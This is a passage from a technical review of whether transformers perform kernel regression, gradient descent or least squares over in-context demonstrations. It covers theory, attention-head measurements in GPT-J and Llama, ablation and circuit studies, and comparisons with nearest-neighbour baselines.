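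Even such a weighted sum is guaranteed only if the labels don't affect the scores. Collins and colleagues and Li and colleagues ensured this by design. In an ordinary prompt, however, a film review and its label occupy separate tokens, so an earlier layer must move information about the review to the label's token before the label's key can represent the review. That key can then also contain information about the label. If it does, changing a label changes the weights, and the head is no longer a linear smoother over the demonstrations.

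A plain kernel average ignores the order of its examples, but transformers add position information to their tokens, and a language model normally lets each token draw only on itself and earlier ones. Tsai and colleagues fit both features into the kernel formula by having the kernel compare positions as well as content and by leaving later tokens out of the sum. The formula still holds, but similarity then depends partly on where a demonstration appears in the prompt.

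The largest difference between a single head and a language model is depth. After the first layer, the vectors that a head compares and averages are no longer the original inputs and labels, because earlier heads have mixed them. Between attention layers, feed-forward blocks can also compute non-linear functions of each token's vector separately, such as the squares in the three-point example. Collins and colleagues say they analyse only one layer because the inputs change in later ones. A stack of kernel averages with non-linear steps in between need not be a kernel average over the demonstrations.

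All these theorems and simulations concern small models trained on synthetic regression tasks, not language models. In a brief check on real text, Shen, Hsu and colleagues gave five sentences to GPT-2, a language model from 2019, sorted one head's attention scores from highest to lowest, and found that the curve had "some kernel shape". But any list of positive weights falls when sorted this way. A useful test has to compare a pretrained model's answers with averages over the demonstrations in its prompt.

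## Do pretrained models perform kernel regression over the examples in a prompt?

Every attention head computes an average by construction, but a language model's answer comes from hundreds of heads and the layers between them. Pretraining determines whether that answer is itself a kernel average over the demonstrations in the prompt. In *Understanding Emergent In-Context Learning from a Kernel Regression Perspective* (2025), the published version of their 2023 preprint, Han, Wang and colleagues argue that the answer is approximately such an average, using a theorem about an ideal predictor and measurements inside GPT-J. Other researchers have since altered or removed parts of newer models to find out what their answers depend on.

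### The Bayesian argument

The theorem builds on *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (2021), which treats in-context learning as inferring what kind of text the prompt is. The paper assumes that pretraining text comes from a mixture of hidden Markov models. A hidden Markov model produces text from a state that the reader never sees. At each step the model emits a token based on the state, and then the state changes at random, with probabilities that depend only on the current state.

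Reviews with sentiment labels might come from one such process and news stories with topic labels from another. To predict the next token well, a model has to infer which process produced the prompt. If the two are equally likely at the start and each demonstration is three times as probable under the sentiment process, the odds after four demonstrations are 81 to 1 in favour of that process.

Han and colleagues give each task its own starting state. For any text x, a matrix records how probable it is to start in one state, produce x and finish in another, for every pair of states. Writing the matrix out as one long vector φ(x) gives the features of x, and the kernel is

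K(x, xᵢ) = φ(x)ᵀ C⁻¹ φ(xᵢ),

where C is the covariance matrix of the features in pretraining text. The theorem says that as the number of demonstrations grows, the ideal Bayesian prediction approaches an average of their labels with these scores as weights, apart from a fixed error.

With probability at least 1 − δ, the two predictions differ by at most

√(ln(4m/δ) / 2n) + η²ε,

plus a term that vanishes exponentially if the demonstrations distinguish the tasks well enough. Here n is the number of demonstrations and m the number of possible outputs. For two labels and δ = 5%, the square root is 0.80 with four demonstrations and 0.16 with 100. Since the predictions are probabilities, the bound guarantees very little for a short prompt.

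The term η²ε doesn't shrink as the prompt gets longer. It arises because C describes pretraining text in general, while the task in the prompt has its own covariance. The number ε measures the mismatch between the inverses of these two matrices, and η bounds the size of the feature vectors. So for a task unlike most of the pretraining text, the kernel average may never match the Bayesian prediction.

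The proof shows that the kernel average is close to the Bayesian prediction because both approach the correct answer for the task, the kernel average up to the fixed error. Any other method that finds the correct answer from enough demonstrations would also be close to the Bayesian prediction, so the proof does not show that the Bayesian predictor computes a kernel average. Moreover, a trained transformer may not be an ideal Bayesian predictor.

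### A kernel with negative weights

The inverse matrix C⁻¹ changes how the formula weights the stored outputs. If each input in the three-point example has the features (1, x), and C is the average product of those features over the three stored points, then at x = 6 the formula gives the stored outputs the same weights as the fitted straight line does. One of those weights is negative, and the prediction is 60.

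The formula is generally a least-squares fit in feature space if C comes from the demonstrations. Han and colleagues take C from pretraining text, so their formula only approximates such a fit. It is still closer to fitting a line than to averaging over neighbours, so the range test cannot refute it.

The theorem therefore doesn't quite match the experiments, which use attention weights as the kernel. Softmax makes those weights positive, so no single attention head can reproduce the theorem's kernel where it is negative.

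### The measurements in GPT-J

Han and colleagues found that GPT-J's attention concentrated on the first few tokens of a prompt, the last few tokens of the query, and the demonstrations' labels. For each of the model's 448 heads (16 in each of 28 layers), they then weighted each demonstration by the highest attention that any of its tokens received. They added up the weights for each label and took the label with the largest total as that head's reconstruction of GPT-J's answer.

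Several heads in neighbouring middle layers did well. On SST-2, a standard set of film-review sentences, the best head matched GPT-J's answer 89.2% of the time according to the preprint's text, but 86.4% according to its table of six tasks. The table below gives the results for the best head on each task. MNLI has three classes, for whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and the other five tasks have two.

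| Task | GPT-J's accuracy | Best head's agreement with GPT-J | Accuracy of the best head's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (SST-2) | 80.5% | 86.4% | 78.9% |
| Film reviews (Rotten Tomatoes) | 67.1% | 83.6% | 69.2% |
| Sentence pairs (MNLI) | 38.3% | 62.8% | 97.4% |
| Hateful tweets | 53.9% | 76.8% | 56.0% |
| Ironic tweets | 51.9% | 73.2% | 58.4% |
| Offensive tweets | 54.2% | 76.8% | 56.0% |

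The kernel average's accuracy depended heavily on the similarity measure. When Han and colleagues replaced the attention weights with similarities from two ready-made sentence encoders, it got only 50% and 52% of the SST-2 sentences right. They also ran each text through GPT-J on its own to check whether the heads attend to demonstrations for which the model would predict similar next tokens. They reported that the correlation was not high, though it was strongest in roughly the same heads that reconstructed the answers well. Linear probes could recover a demonstration's label from the value vectors and GPT-J's prediction for its text from the key vectors, as the theory requires.

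These results are suggestive, but the agreement figures make the evidence look stronger than it is. Picking the best of 448 heads after seeing the scores favours heads that did well by luck. A single head chosen for its average over all the tasks agreed with GPT-J between 62% and 82% of the time. With only two classes, high agreement can also arise by chance. If a model and a head each independently answered "not offensive" for 85% of tweets, they would be expected to agree on 74.5% of them. GPT-J was also barely more accurate than a coin flip on the tweets, so there was little learning for kernel regression to explain.

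The MNLI figures can't all describe the same head and the same test items. A head that is right on 97.4% of items and a model that is right on 38.3% can agree on at most 40.9%, since both can be right on at most 38.3% and both wrong on at most 2.6%. The reported agreement is 62.8%. The head-based figures for hateful and offensive tweets are also identical to three decimal places, which may be a copying error. The SST-2 and Rotten Tomatoes results are better evidence because GPT-J had clearly learned something on those datasets.

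Han and colleagues also didn't change any attention weights to see whether the answers changed. *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression* (2026) notes that the kernel structure they describe is implicit, and builds it explicitly into models for tables of data. Those models use averaging by design, but for a language model, researchers have to show that the answer depends on it.

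### Heads that match and copy

The induction head, described in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022), is the best-known candidate for such a mechanism. A head in an earlier layer copies information about each token into the token after it. The induction head then attends to tokens whose predecessor matches the current token, and copies them. Suppose a text contains "San Francisco" twice and "San Diego" once. At the next "San", a head that weights all three matches equally gives "Francisco" two thirds of the weight. This is kernel regression over the prompt, with a kernel that is 1 when the preceding token matches the current one and 0 otherwise.

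The 2022 paper measured in-context learning by how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. A model can score higher on that measure just by copying repeated phrases. Classifying a new film review requires looser matching, because the review may share no words with any example in the prompt.

Researchers test whether heads matter by ablating them, that is, removing their output or replacing it with something uninformative. In *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025), ablating every induction head reduced models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters to chance on artificial token sequences, while a model with three billion parameters kept a little of its ability. Ablating the same number of other heads did little harm. In *Reading Without a Reader* (2026), a milder test that removed only the strongest induction head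 significantly reduced copying in three small models but had weak or insignificant effects in the GPT-2 family.

The results for labelled sentences are less uniform. Yu and Ananiadou (2024) used labels with no relevant meaning, such as "foo" and "bar", so a model had to learn the mapping from the demonstrations. Intervening on 1% of the attention heads cut accuracy from 87.6% to 24.4%. When the prediction shifted from "foo" to "bar", these heads' attention had moved from the "foo" to the "bar" positions, as expected of a kernel average, whose prediction changes when the weights on its fixed labels change.

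*Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (Yin and Steinhardt, 2025) compared induction heads in 12 models with function-vector heads, whose output encodes the overall task. Few-shot performance depended mainly on the function-vector heads, especially in the larger models. This counts against the kernel account, because a model that has a summary of the task does not need to compare the query with each demonstration.

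Induction heads may also play a different role from the one in the kernel account. *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning* (Yang, Cho and Inoue, 2025) distinguishes recognition heads, which identify the possible labels, from correct-label heads, which favour the right one. In Llama 3 8B, ablating the top 3% of recognition heads cut the share of answers that were one of the prompt's labels from nearly 100% to about 20%. Ablating the top 3% of correct-label heads reduced accuracy by about 30% but left most answers within the label set. Induction heads overlapped mostly with the recognition heads. In kernel regression, the same weights determine both which labels are possible and which one is predicted, whereas in Llama largely separate heads seem to do these two things.

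In *Revisiting In-context Learning Inference Circuit in Large Language Models*, Cho, Kato and colleagues (2024) cut attention connections in Llama 3 8B to measure how much of the benefit of demonstrations comes from label copying. With four demonstrations, the model classified 68.55% of texts correctly. Blocking the query from reading the demonstrations' labels in every layer lowered accuracy by 10.2 percentage points, while removing the same number of other connections lowered it by 0.06. Removing the demonstrations altogether lowered it by 17.9 points. Direct label reading therefore accounted for somewhat more than half of the benefit, and the rest came through other routes. For example, the token just before each label may already hold a prediction based on earlier demonstrations, which later tokens can copy.

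The same experiments complicate the idea that heads measure similarity. More than half of the induction heads in Llama 3 70B did not attend to the correct labels. Most heads copied labels almost at random, which pushes the answer towards the most frequent label. Only a minority compared the texts along directions that suited the task. In *Beyond the Induction Circuit*, Cho and Inoue also object to explanations based on induction heads because copying can't produce the right label when it never appears in the prompt.

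### Matching by class

*A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (Gao and Gao, 2026) traced the whole process in three models with three to four billion parameters. The prompts contained up to 12 labelled sentences, mostly with two classes and often with invented labels. Gao and Gao made pairs of prompts that differed in one place, then moved internal vectors from one prompt's run into the other's to see which vectors carried the difference.

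About twenty heads in the middle layers write the class of each sentence into the label token that follows it, where it serves as the label's key. At the query, about ninety heads in the upper layers, which Gao and Gao call readers, compare the query's class with the keys and copy the matching labels. When they swapped the two labels throughout a prompt for Qwen3-4B, value vectors at the label tokens in nine layers carried 86% of the effect. When they replaced the sentence before one label with a sentence of the other class, the odds of the original answer fell by a factor of about 18, and the key vectors carried most of that change. So the inputs mainly set the weights, and the labels supply the values that the heads average, as in the kernel regression formula.

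Ablating 20 readers together roughly halved the odds of the correct label, while ablating 20 random heads from the same layers made almost no difference. Removing any single reader lowered the odds by at most about 9%, even though one reader's attention already tended to favour the right class. So the heads that Han and colleagues picked out could have closely reproduced GPT-J's answers while contributing very little to them.

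Gao and Gao also argue that only a demonstration's class affects the answer. Replacing a sentence with another of the same class and length barely changed the odds on average. If they are right, the kernel has just two values, one for matching classes and one for different classes, and the weighted average of the labels amounts to classifying the query and then giving the label that usually follows that class. But a kernel that also responds to finer resemblance could produce a similar result, because some replacements would be closer to the query and others further away, so their effects would largely cancel out. A better test would sort the replacements by their distance from the query. Their finding that the key for each task lies along a single direction gives their view some support, though positions along one direction can still vary by degree.

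Other parts of the circuit depart from a plain average. The models retrieved the right label only about 20% of the time with one demonstration per class, but 60–80% with two and 96% with six. Early heads detect whether any label has appeared twice. If none has, the readers mostly attend to the first token of the prompt and copy no label. A kernel average would use a single good match even if its label never recurred. This switch mainly changes how much attention the demonstrations get in total and has less effect on how the readers divide it among them, so the readers could still divide it roughly as a kernel would. But that total depends on the labels, so the circuit as a whole is not a linear smoother.

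Prompt length also matters. The most selective label-reading heads in Qwen3-4B kept about 35% of their attention on the first token whether the prompt had 12 demonstrations or 18. If similarity scores were fixed, the extra demonstrations should have reduced that share. A fixed-score formula fitted to 12-demonstration prompts overestimated attention to the matching labels for more than 90% of heads at 18 demonstrations. Another two dozen heads suppress whichever label came last. Ablating them roughly quadrupled the odds of the correct label but left the model biased towards the most recent one.

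Gao and Gao found the same kinds of parts in models of one family from 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, and the heads still retrieved labels after the models were trained to follow instructions. The strongest models of 2026 are far larger, and nobody has traced a comparable circuit in them. When the labels were the natural names of the classes, the answer depended on the words' meanings as well as the demonstrations in the prompt. The readers carried the influence of the demonstrations, but the influence of the meanings came from elsewhere in the model.

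The models could not learn some tasks, such as classifying examples by a word's third letter or by rules about digits, however many demonstrations the prompt contained. Their internal vectors at the query did not represent those properties in a form the readers could match. When Gao and Gao wrote the missing class into the label tokens by hand, accuracy on such tasks rose from 50% to 71%.

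## Are gradient descent and ridge regression rivals of the kernel account or versions of it?

Many researchers explain in-context learning without mentioning kernels. They propose that a transformer fits a small linear model to the demonstrations while it processes the prompt, either by gradient descent or by ridge regression. Both methods produce a rule, but the rule's predictions are still weighted sums of the demonstrations' labels. Both are therefore linear smoothers, like kernel regression, and differ from it only in the weights.

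### One gradient step is a weighted sum

The gradient descent in this proposal does not touch the transformer's own weights. It adjusts the coefficients w of a small linear model, which exists only in the vectors that the transformer computes from the prompt. The linear model predicts w·x, and its squared error on n demonstrations is (1/2n) Σᵢ (w·xᵢ − yᵢ)². If the coefficients start at zero, one step of size η moves them to (η/n) Σᵢ yᵢxᵢ. The prediction for a query x is then

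ŷ(x) = (η/n) Σᵢ yᵢ (xᵢ·x).

Linear attention, which leaves out softmax, computes exactly this sum when the inputs serve as keys and the labels as values. Von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, give weights that make a single attention layer carry out the gradient descent step, and point out that the result is also a kernel smoother with the dot product as its kernel. But it lacks the Nadaraya-Watson denominator, so the weights on the labels need not sum to one.

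We can also group the terms as ((η/n) Σᵢ yᵢxᵢ)·x. In the first version, the model compares the query with each demonstration and adds up the labels. In the second, it reduces the demonstrations to a rule, in the form of a list of coefficients, and applies that rule to the query. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes linear attention in the second way. Since both versions give the same number for every prompt, we can't distinguish them by testing a model's answers.

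In the three-point example, the products xᵢyᵢ add up to 140 and the squared inputs to 14. If η/n is 1/14, a single step gives a slope of 10 and a prediction of 60 at x = 6.

### The weights behind ridge regression and Gaussian processes

Ridge regression has an exact solution. If the rows of a matrix X hold the inputs, the coefficients are (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹Xᵀy, where λ sets the penalty on large coefficients, and the prediction is

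ŷ(x) = Σᵢ [xᵀ(XᵀX + λI)⁻¹xᵢ] yᵢ.

The square brackets contain the weight on each label. Setting λ to zero gives ordinary least squares.

Kernel ridge regression replaces the dot products with a kernel. Its prediction is k(x)ᵀ(K + λI)⁻¹y, where K holds the similarity of every pair of stored inputs and k(x) holds their similarities to the query. If the kernel is the dot product, this is ordinary ridge regression. Gaussian-process regression assumes the unknown function is random and its values at similar inputs are correlated. Its average prediction follows the same formula, with λ equal to the variance of the label noise.

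Shen, Cloninger and colleagues write both least squares and Nadaraya-Watson regression in the form Σᵢ K(x, xᵢ)yᵢ. In Nadaraya-Watson regression, each example's weight is its own score divided by the sum of all the scores, so the other examples affect it only through that sum. In least squares, each weight depends on how all the stored inputs are arranged, because computing it involves inverting a matrix built from those inputs.

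For a straight line with an intercept (a constant term), the weight on the i-th output is 1/n + (x − x̄)(xᵢ − x̄)/Σⱼ(xⱼ − x̄)², where x̄ is the mean of the stored inputs. At x = 6 in the three-point example, this is 1/3 + 2(xᵢ − 2), which gives the line's weights of −5/3, 1/3 and 7/3.

| Method | Weights on 10, 20 and 30 at x = 6 | Sum of weights | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel regression, Gaussian, bandwidth 1 | 0.00, 0.03, 0.97 | 1 | 29.7 |
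| One gradient step, η/n = 1/14 | 0.43, 0.86, 1.29 | 2.57 | 60 |
| Ridge regression without intercept, λ = 1 | 0.40, 0.80, 1.20 | 2.40 | 56 |
| Least-squares line with intercept | −1.67, 0.33, 2.33 | 1 | 60 |
| Gaussian process, same Gaussian kernel, no noise | 0.01, −0.02, 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.3 |

A linear smoother can predict values outside the range of the stored outputs only if some weights are negative or the weights do not sum to one. Such weights don't guarantee sensible extrapolation. The Gaussian process's prediction returns almost to zero at x = 6, because its kernel gives distant points almost no correlation and its default prediction is zero. So the predictions of two methods with the same kernel can differ almost as much as those of a kernel average and a fitted line.

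### What further layers add

A transformer with several layers can take several gradient steps. In von Oswald and colleagues' construction, each layer subtracts from every label the amount its step adds to the prediction for that point, and the next layer works on what remains. Suppose η/n is 1/20 in the three-point example. The first layer raises the slope from 0 to 7, predicts 42 at x = 6, and replaces the labels with 3, 6 and 9. The second layer raises the prediction to 54.6 and the third to 58.4.

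Von Oswald and colleagues argue that the kernel-smoothing view is limited because it comes from looking at only one layer. Their objection holds if smoothing means averaging the labels, but the stack of layers is still a linear smoother. Each step is linear in the labels, so the final prediction is a weighted sum of the original labels, with weights that depend only on the inputs.

Cheng, Chen and Sra (2023), in *Transformers Implement Functional Gradient Descent to Learn Non-Linear Functions In Context*, extend the construction to other kernels. Each layer updates a whole function f:

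f_new(x) = f(x) + r Σᵢ (yᵢ − f(xᵢ)) K(x, xᵢ),

where r is the step size. Softmax attention with an exponential kernel does almost the same thing, except that it divides the sum by the total similarity. If f starts at zero and r is one, the first softmax layer is exactly Nadaraya-Watson regression, and the second averages the errors that the first has left.

With a Gaussian kernel of bandwidth 1, the first layer predicts 29.7 at x = 6. Its predictions of 15 at x = 1 and 25 at x = 3 leave errors of −5 and 5. Adding a kernel-weighted average of these errors raises the prediction at x = 6 to 34.6, and further layers bring it towards 39.5. Kernel regression applied repeatedly to its own errors can therefore predict values above every stored output, but here it never reaches the 60 that the line predicts.

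Cheng and colleagues prove that if a Gaussian process generates the labels and the attention layers use its kernel, the predictions approach the best possible ones as layers are added. Their experiments on small transformers were mostly consistent with this. Among the non-softmax types of attention, the one that matched the kernel behind the labels had the lowest error. Softmax did better than the matching exponential attention with three layers and at least six demonstrations, but worse with five or more layers and six demonstrations. They conjecture that softmax needs fewer steps but uses the data less efficiently. Collins and colleagues object that the guarantee requires the two kernels to match exactly and doesn't cover softmax, which is not a kernel in the required sense.

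### Which algorithm small transformers learn

These constructions show what a transformer could compute. To find out what training produces, von Oswald and colleagues trained a single linear attention layer on linear tasks with ten demonstrations of ten numbers each. Its predictions were almost identical to those of one gradient step with the best step size, even on inputs of a different scale from those in training. After a simple rescaling, its weights also matched the construction. *Transformers learn to implement preconditioned gradient descent for in-context learning* (2023) supports this result with a proof, summarised by Cheng and colleagues, that the best weights for one linear layer closely resemble the construction but adjust the step for each direction in the input.

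In von Oswald and colleagues' experiments, a single softmax head could not match the gradient step, but two heads came much closer. When scores are small, the softmax weight on each demonstration is roughly a positive constant, the same for all demonstrations, plus a small term that depends on its score. The second head learned to subtract the constant, which allowed negative weights.

Deeper linear transformers did better than plain gradient descent with one step per layer. Von Oswald and colleagues could describe them with a variant of gradient descent they call GD++, which also transforms the inputs at each layer so that later steps make faster progress. With five layers, the error was close to zero.

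*What learning algorithm is in-context learning?* (Akyürek, Schuurmans and colleagues, 2022) compared the predictions of more conventional transformers, which have softmax and feed-forward blocks, to those of several standard predictors. As in *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?* (2022), each prompt came from a new random linear function. On noiseless data, a 16-layer model's predictions nearly matched those of least squares and were much further from averages over the three nearest neighbours.

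The algorithm that best matched a model depended on the model's depth. A model with one layer came closest to a single gradient step, though not very close. Models with two to four layers were closest to ridge regression, and those with eight or more to least squares. When Akyürek and colleagues added noise to the labels, the value of λ in the ridge formula that best described the model rose with the noise. It was always the value that Bayesian statistics recommends, the noise variance divided by the variance of the true coefficients. λ therefore works much like the bandwidth in kernel regression, since both rise when labels are less reliable.

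For deep models, one group finds GD++, an improved form of gradient descent, and the other finds least squares. Both descriptions can fit the same predictions, because enough steps of GD++ on noiseless data end up close to the least-squares answer. Akyürek and colleagues also trained a small network on their models' internal vectors, and it could recover Σᵢ yᵢxᵢ around layer 7 and the least-squares coefficients around layer 12. This suggests that the models compute a rule on the way to an answer, although information can be present in a layer without affecting the output.

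### Do language models trained on text do the same?

Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023), in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, object that none of this shows how ordinary language models learn from a prompt. The small transformers were trained on in-context regression, the same kind of task they were tested on, whereas a language model is trained to predict text.

They also consider the constructed weights implausible. In a model the size of LLaMA-7B, an open language model from 2023, the construction would need more than 99.99% of the entries in the query and key matrices to be zero, and the real matrices are far denser. This argument is weak because von Oswald and colleagues' construction fixes only certain products of matrices. Applying the same rotation to all the queries and keys fills the matrices with non-zero numbers without changing any attention score.

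Their experiments are more persuasive. They gave LLaMA-7B up to eight demonstrations in a prompt, then separately fine-tuned it (trained it further) on the same demonstrations and removed them from the prompt. The model's next-token predictions were clearly different under the two procedures. Reordering the demonstrations changed the answers less than switching to fine-tuning did. After fine-tuning on eight film reviews, the model labelled 49% of new ones correctly, and it needed 512 reviews to reach 75%. A few demonstrations in the prompt were enough for comparable accuracy.

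LLaMA-7B's answers also varied with the order of the demonstrations, which full-batch gradient descent ignores. They varied more with order than they did after fine-tuning with methods that process examples one at a time. This rules out plain kernel regression over an unordered prompt as much as it rules out gradient descent.

*In-context Learning and Gradient Descent Revisited* (Deutch, Magar and colleagues, 2023) re-examined the best-known evidence from real language models, which was Dai and colleagues' finding that demonstrations change a model's internal vectors in much the same direction as fine-tuning does. Untrained models, which can't learn in context, scored about as well on this measure. On film reviews, for example, the similarity was 0.05 for the trained model and 0.09 for the untrained one. A second measure, based on changes in attention scores, was higher for trained models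 on three of five datasets, so some resemblance may be real.

Another reason to doubt the match is that fine-tuning changes each layer using information from later layers, but when a model reads a prompt, each layer receives information only from earlier ones. A version of gradient descent that respects this limit raised the average similarity on the first measure from 0.10 to 0.17, which is still low.

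These results are strong evidence against the claim that a prompt has the same effect as fine-tuning the language model itself. They are weaker evidence against the proposal by von Oswald and colleagues and Akyürek and colleagues that the model runs a small regression inside its activations, because such a regression does not require information from later layers. Shen, Mishra and Khashabi tried to test this smaller claim by fine-tuning only one layer's value matrix, and again found a gap. But they could not search every part of the model where such a regression might be, and they acknowledge that a universal equivalence may be too strong a hypothesis to test.

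### Work since 2025

Later work has connected the two accounts more closely but has not settled what language models do. *Test-time regression* (2025) treats each attention layer as the solution to a regression problem posed by the earlier tokens. Linear attention fits one linear function to all of them. When queries and keys have fixed length, softmax attention fits a constant, giving most weight to tokens whose keys are closest to the query, and that constant is the Nadaraya-Watson average.

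Averaging and fitting a rule are the ends of a range of methods. *Local Linear Attention* (2025) proposes a layer in between, which fits a line near the query. In the three-point example, such a fit gives 60 at x = 6 at any bandwidth, because the stored points lie on a line. The method resembles the hybrid model that best described DeLosh and colleagues' students, who seemed to recall the nearest example and extend the local slope.

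*In-Context Learning as Implicit Policy Gradient* (Kaneko and Baldwin, 2026) extends the gradient account beyond fixed labels to prompts that contain a model's earlier attempts and their scores. It shows that attention can combine the attempts in proportion to their scores, much as a standard reinforcement learning algorithm does, but the match is exact only under simplifying conditions. *How Does Chain-of-Thought Supervision Teach Models to Reason?* (2026) studies a model that is trained on the successive steps of gradient descent and then repeats those steps on new linear tasks. Because the training data contains the algorithm, the model's success would not show that training on ordinary text produces it.

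*Learning without training* (2025) notes that most tests of the gradient account on standard transformers use prompts made of input-output pairs. In May 2026, the review *High-Dimensional Statistics* still called the claim that each layer performs one gradient step a debated hypothesis. Gao and Gao traced a circuit in small language models in which heads match the query's class and copy labels. This looks more like one round of weighted averaging than repeated error correction.

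### Which differences an experiment could detect

Some of the disagreement is only about what to call the same predictor. One gradient step from zero gives the same predictor as linear attention with the right scaling, and ridge regression gives the same predictor as a Gaussian process with a dot-product kernel. A researcher who reports that a model "does ridge regression, not kernel regression" has rejected the Nadaraya-Watson average with a local kernel, but not kernel methods in general.

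Kernel regression and least squares do differ in how much weight they give distant examples. Suppose we add the point x = 20 with output 200 to the three-point example and predict the output at x = 2.5. A least-squares line through zero gives the new point a weight of 0.12 and the point at 3 a weight of only 0.018, so changing the distant label has nearly seven times the effect of changing the nearby one by the same amount. Kernel regression with bandwidth 1 gives the distant label practically no weight. An experimenter can measure this difference by changing one label at a time and recording how much the prediction changes.

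Repeated examples provide another test. If the point at 3 appears twice in the original store, the Gaussian kernel average at x = 2.5 rises from 22.7 to 24.8, because the average now counts the value 30 twice. The fitted line still gives 25, and the prediction of a noiseless Gaussian process doesn't change either. The range test also distinguishes a single kernel average from a fitted line, but not from several averaging layers in a row.

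The methods also need different amounts of data. Eight noiseless demonstrations are normally enough to determine a linear function of eight numbers, while a local average over the same eight-dimensional inputs needs far more to predict accurately. A model that predicts almost perfectly after eight demonstrations is not averaging over neighbours in the original input space, but it could still be averaging in a feature space where only one or two directions matter.

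Researchers have to intervene on a model's internal vectors to find out whether it computes a rule or compares the query with each demonstration. If the model stores coefficients and uses them, replacing them with coefficients from another prompt should change its answers to every query to fit that prompt's task, even though the original labels are still in the context. In a language model, the function-vector heads that Yin and Steinhardt studied are natural places to try this, because their output encodes the task as a whole.

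## Do language models predict better than nearest-neighbour baselines?

A language model that copied the closest demonstration in its prompt would make the same errors as a nearest-neighbour predictor that used the same distance measure. Researchers can therefore look for copying by comparing errors. They don't need access to a model's internal vectors, so they can test closed models such as GPT-4. Many of the models they have tested beat nearest-neighbour predictors, some by a wide margin. But the result depends on the distance measure researchers choose, and a model can beat nearest neighbours using many methods, including kernel regression.

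### Transformers trained on synthetic tasks

In *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?*, Shivam Garg and colleagues trained a 12-layer transformer on linear functions of 20 numbers. The transformer predicted far better than an average over the three nearest demonstrations. Its squared error was 0.02 with 20 demonstrations and 0.0006 with 40, on a scale where always answering zero scores 1. Least squares has no error with 20 or more demonstrations, because 20 noiseless demonstrations determine the function.

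Their most direct test for a neighbour search fixed the sign of each of the 20 numbers across a prompt's demonstrations, but not in the query. The query almost never had the same signs, so the demonstrations all lay to one side of it. The transformer's error rose to 0.062 with 20 demonstrations and 0.004 with 40. These errors were several times larger than usual, but still close to those of least squares and much lower than those of the nearest-neighbour average.

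The transformer was not reusing a function from its training data either. It had seen 32 million functions in training, and the best match among them for a new function would leave an average error of about 0.2. It could still have been combining several stored functions, because weighted sums of 20 suitable functions can produce any linear function of 20 numbers.

Another experiment by Garg and colleagues rules out every linear smoother, including nearest neighbours, as a model of the transformer they trained. Each function depended on only three of the 20 numbers, and the three changed from prompt to prompt. A linear smoother can't use this, because its weights don't depend on the labels, and the labels are the only evidence of which numbers matter. With ten demonstrations, the best possible linear smoother is least squares, which has an average error of 0.5 on this task. The transformer's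 error was 0.09, close to the 0.08 of lasso, a form of regression that sets many coefficients to exactly zero. So this transformer was not doing kernel regression, ridge regression or Gaussian-process regression over the demonstrations with any kernel fixed in advance. It could have been smoothing only if its kernel depended on the labels.

### Logical rules on strings of bits

Bhattamishra, Patel and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding In-Context Learning in Transformers and LLMs*, trained transformers to label strings of ones and zeros. A conjunction outputs 1 only if certain bits have the required values, for example if bits 2 and 7 are 1 and bit 6 is 0. A majority function outputs the more common value among a chosen set of bits. A two-bit parity outputs 1 if exactly one of two chosen bits is 1. The table gives accuracy on the last string in a prompt, after the model has seen the labels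 of all the others.

| Task | Strings in the prompt | Nearest neighbour | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conjunctions of 28 bits | 70 | 81.3% | 100% |
| Majority, 28 bits | 100 | 67.8% | 91.5% |
| Parity of two bits out of 10 | 140 | 81.7% | 53.7% |
| Parity of three bits out of 20 | 140 | 55.3% | 49.1% |
| Labels copied from the nearest neighbour, 10 bits | 100 | 100% | 100% |

Nearest neighbours do well on the two-bit parity because there are only 1,024 possible strings, so the closest demonstration usually differs from the query in a single bit. Eight times out of ten that bit is irrelevant, so the label is the same. The last row shows that transformers can learn to search for neighbours perfectly when the labels require it. Yet transformers trained on parities did not learn even this partial solution, and did little better than guessing. Their failure is therefore also evidence against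 nearest-neighbour prediction, at least when distance is the number of differing bits.

An LSTM, a recurrent network without attention, also reached 100% on conjunctions, so a successful in-context learner need not use attention's weighted average over the demonstrations. The LSTM reached only 79.1% on the nearest-neighbour task.

Some transformers could also learn a function from very few examples. Bhattamishra and colleagues trained them on prompts that opened with a teaching sequence, a short list of examples that fits only one function of the given type. For a conjunction that involves k bits, k + 2 examples are enough. The transformers labelled later strings almost perfectly, although most strings are far from every example in such a short list. One transformer trained on prompts with and without teaching sequences used them when they were present and learned more gradually when they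 were not, so a model's procedure can depend on the prompt even for a single task.

To test whether training on ordinary text produces similar abilities, they froze the weights of GPT-2 and trained only new input and output layers around it. In the nearest-neighbour task, the first 20 strings had random labels, and each of the next 80 had the label of the most similar earlier string. The frozen model labelled those 80 almost perfectly, while a transformer with random frozen weights did little better than chance. Some of GPT-2's heads attended to the label of the earlier string most similar to the current one, much as induction heads attend to the token that followed an earlier match.

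Pretraining on text evidently produced heads that can do nearest-neighbour prediction once a trained input layer puts the strings into a form they can match. That doesn't establish that GPT-2 uses these heads this way on ordinary prompts. On conjunctions, the frozen model did better than nearest neighbours but much worse than transformers trained for the task.

### Pretrained models against 70 nearest-neighbour predictors

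Bhattamishra and colleagues also gave the strings as plain text to GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo and LLaMA-2-70B, with no extra training. On conjunctions and majority functions of up to seven bits, all three did at least as well as nearest neighbours. With 15 bits, GPT-4 still did slightly better than nearest neighbours.

Vacareanu, Negru and colleagues (2024), in *From Words to Numbers*, ran a much broader comparison. They gave language models 50 input-output pairs, asked for the output at a new input, and repeated this 100 times for each kind of function. On linear functions with three inputs, only one of which mattered, Claude 3 Opus had an average error of 0.14, on outputs typically in the tens. The average error was 0.12 for linear regression and 2.26 for GPT-4. Gradient boosting and random forests, two strong general-purpose methods built from decision trees, had average errors of 2.58 and 5.32.

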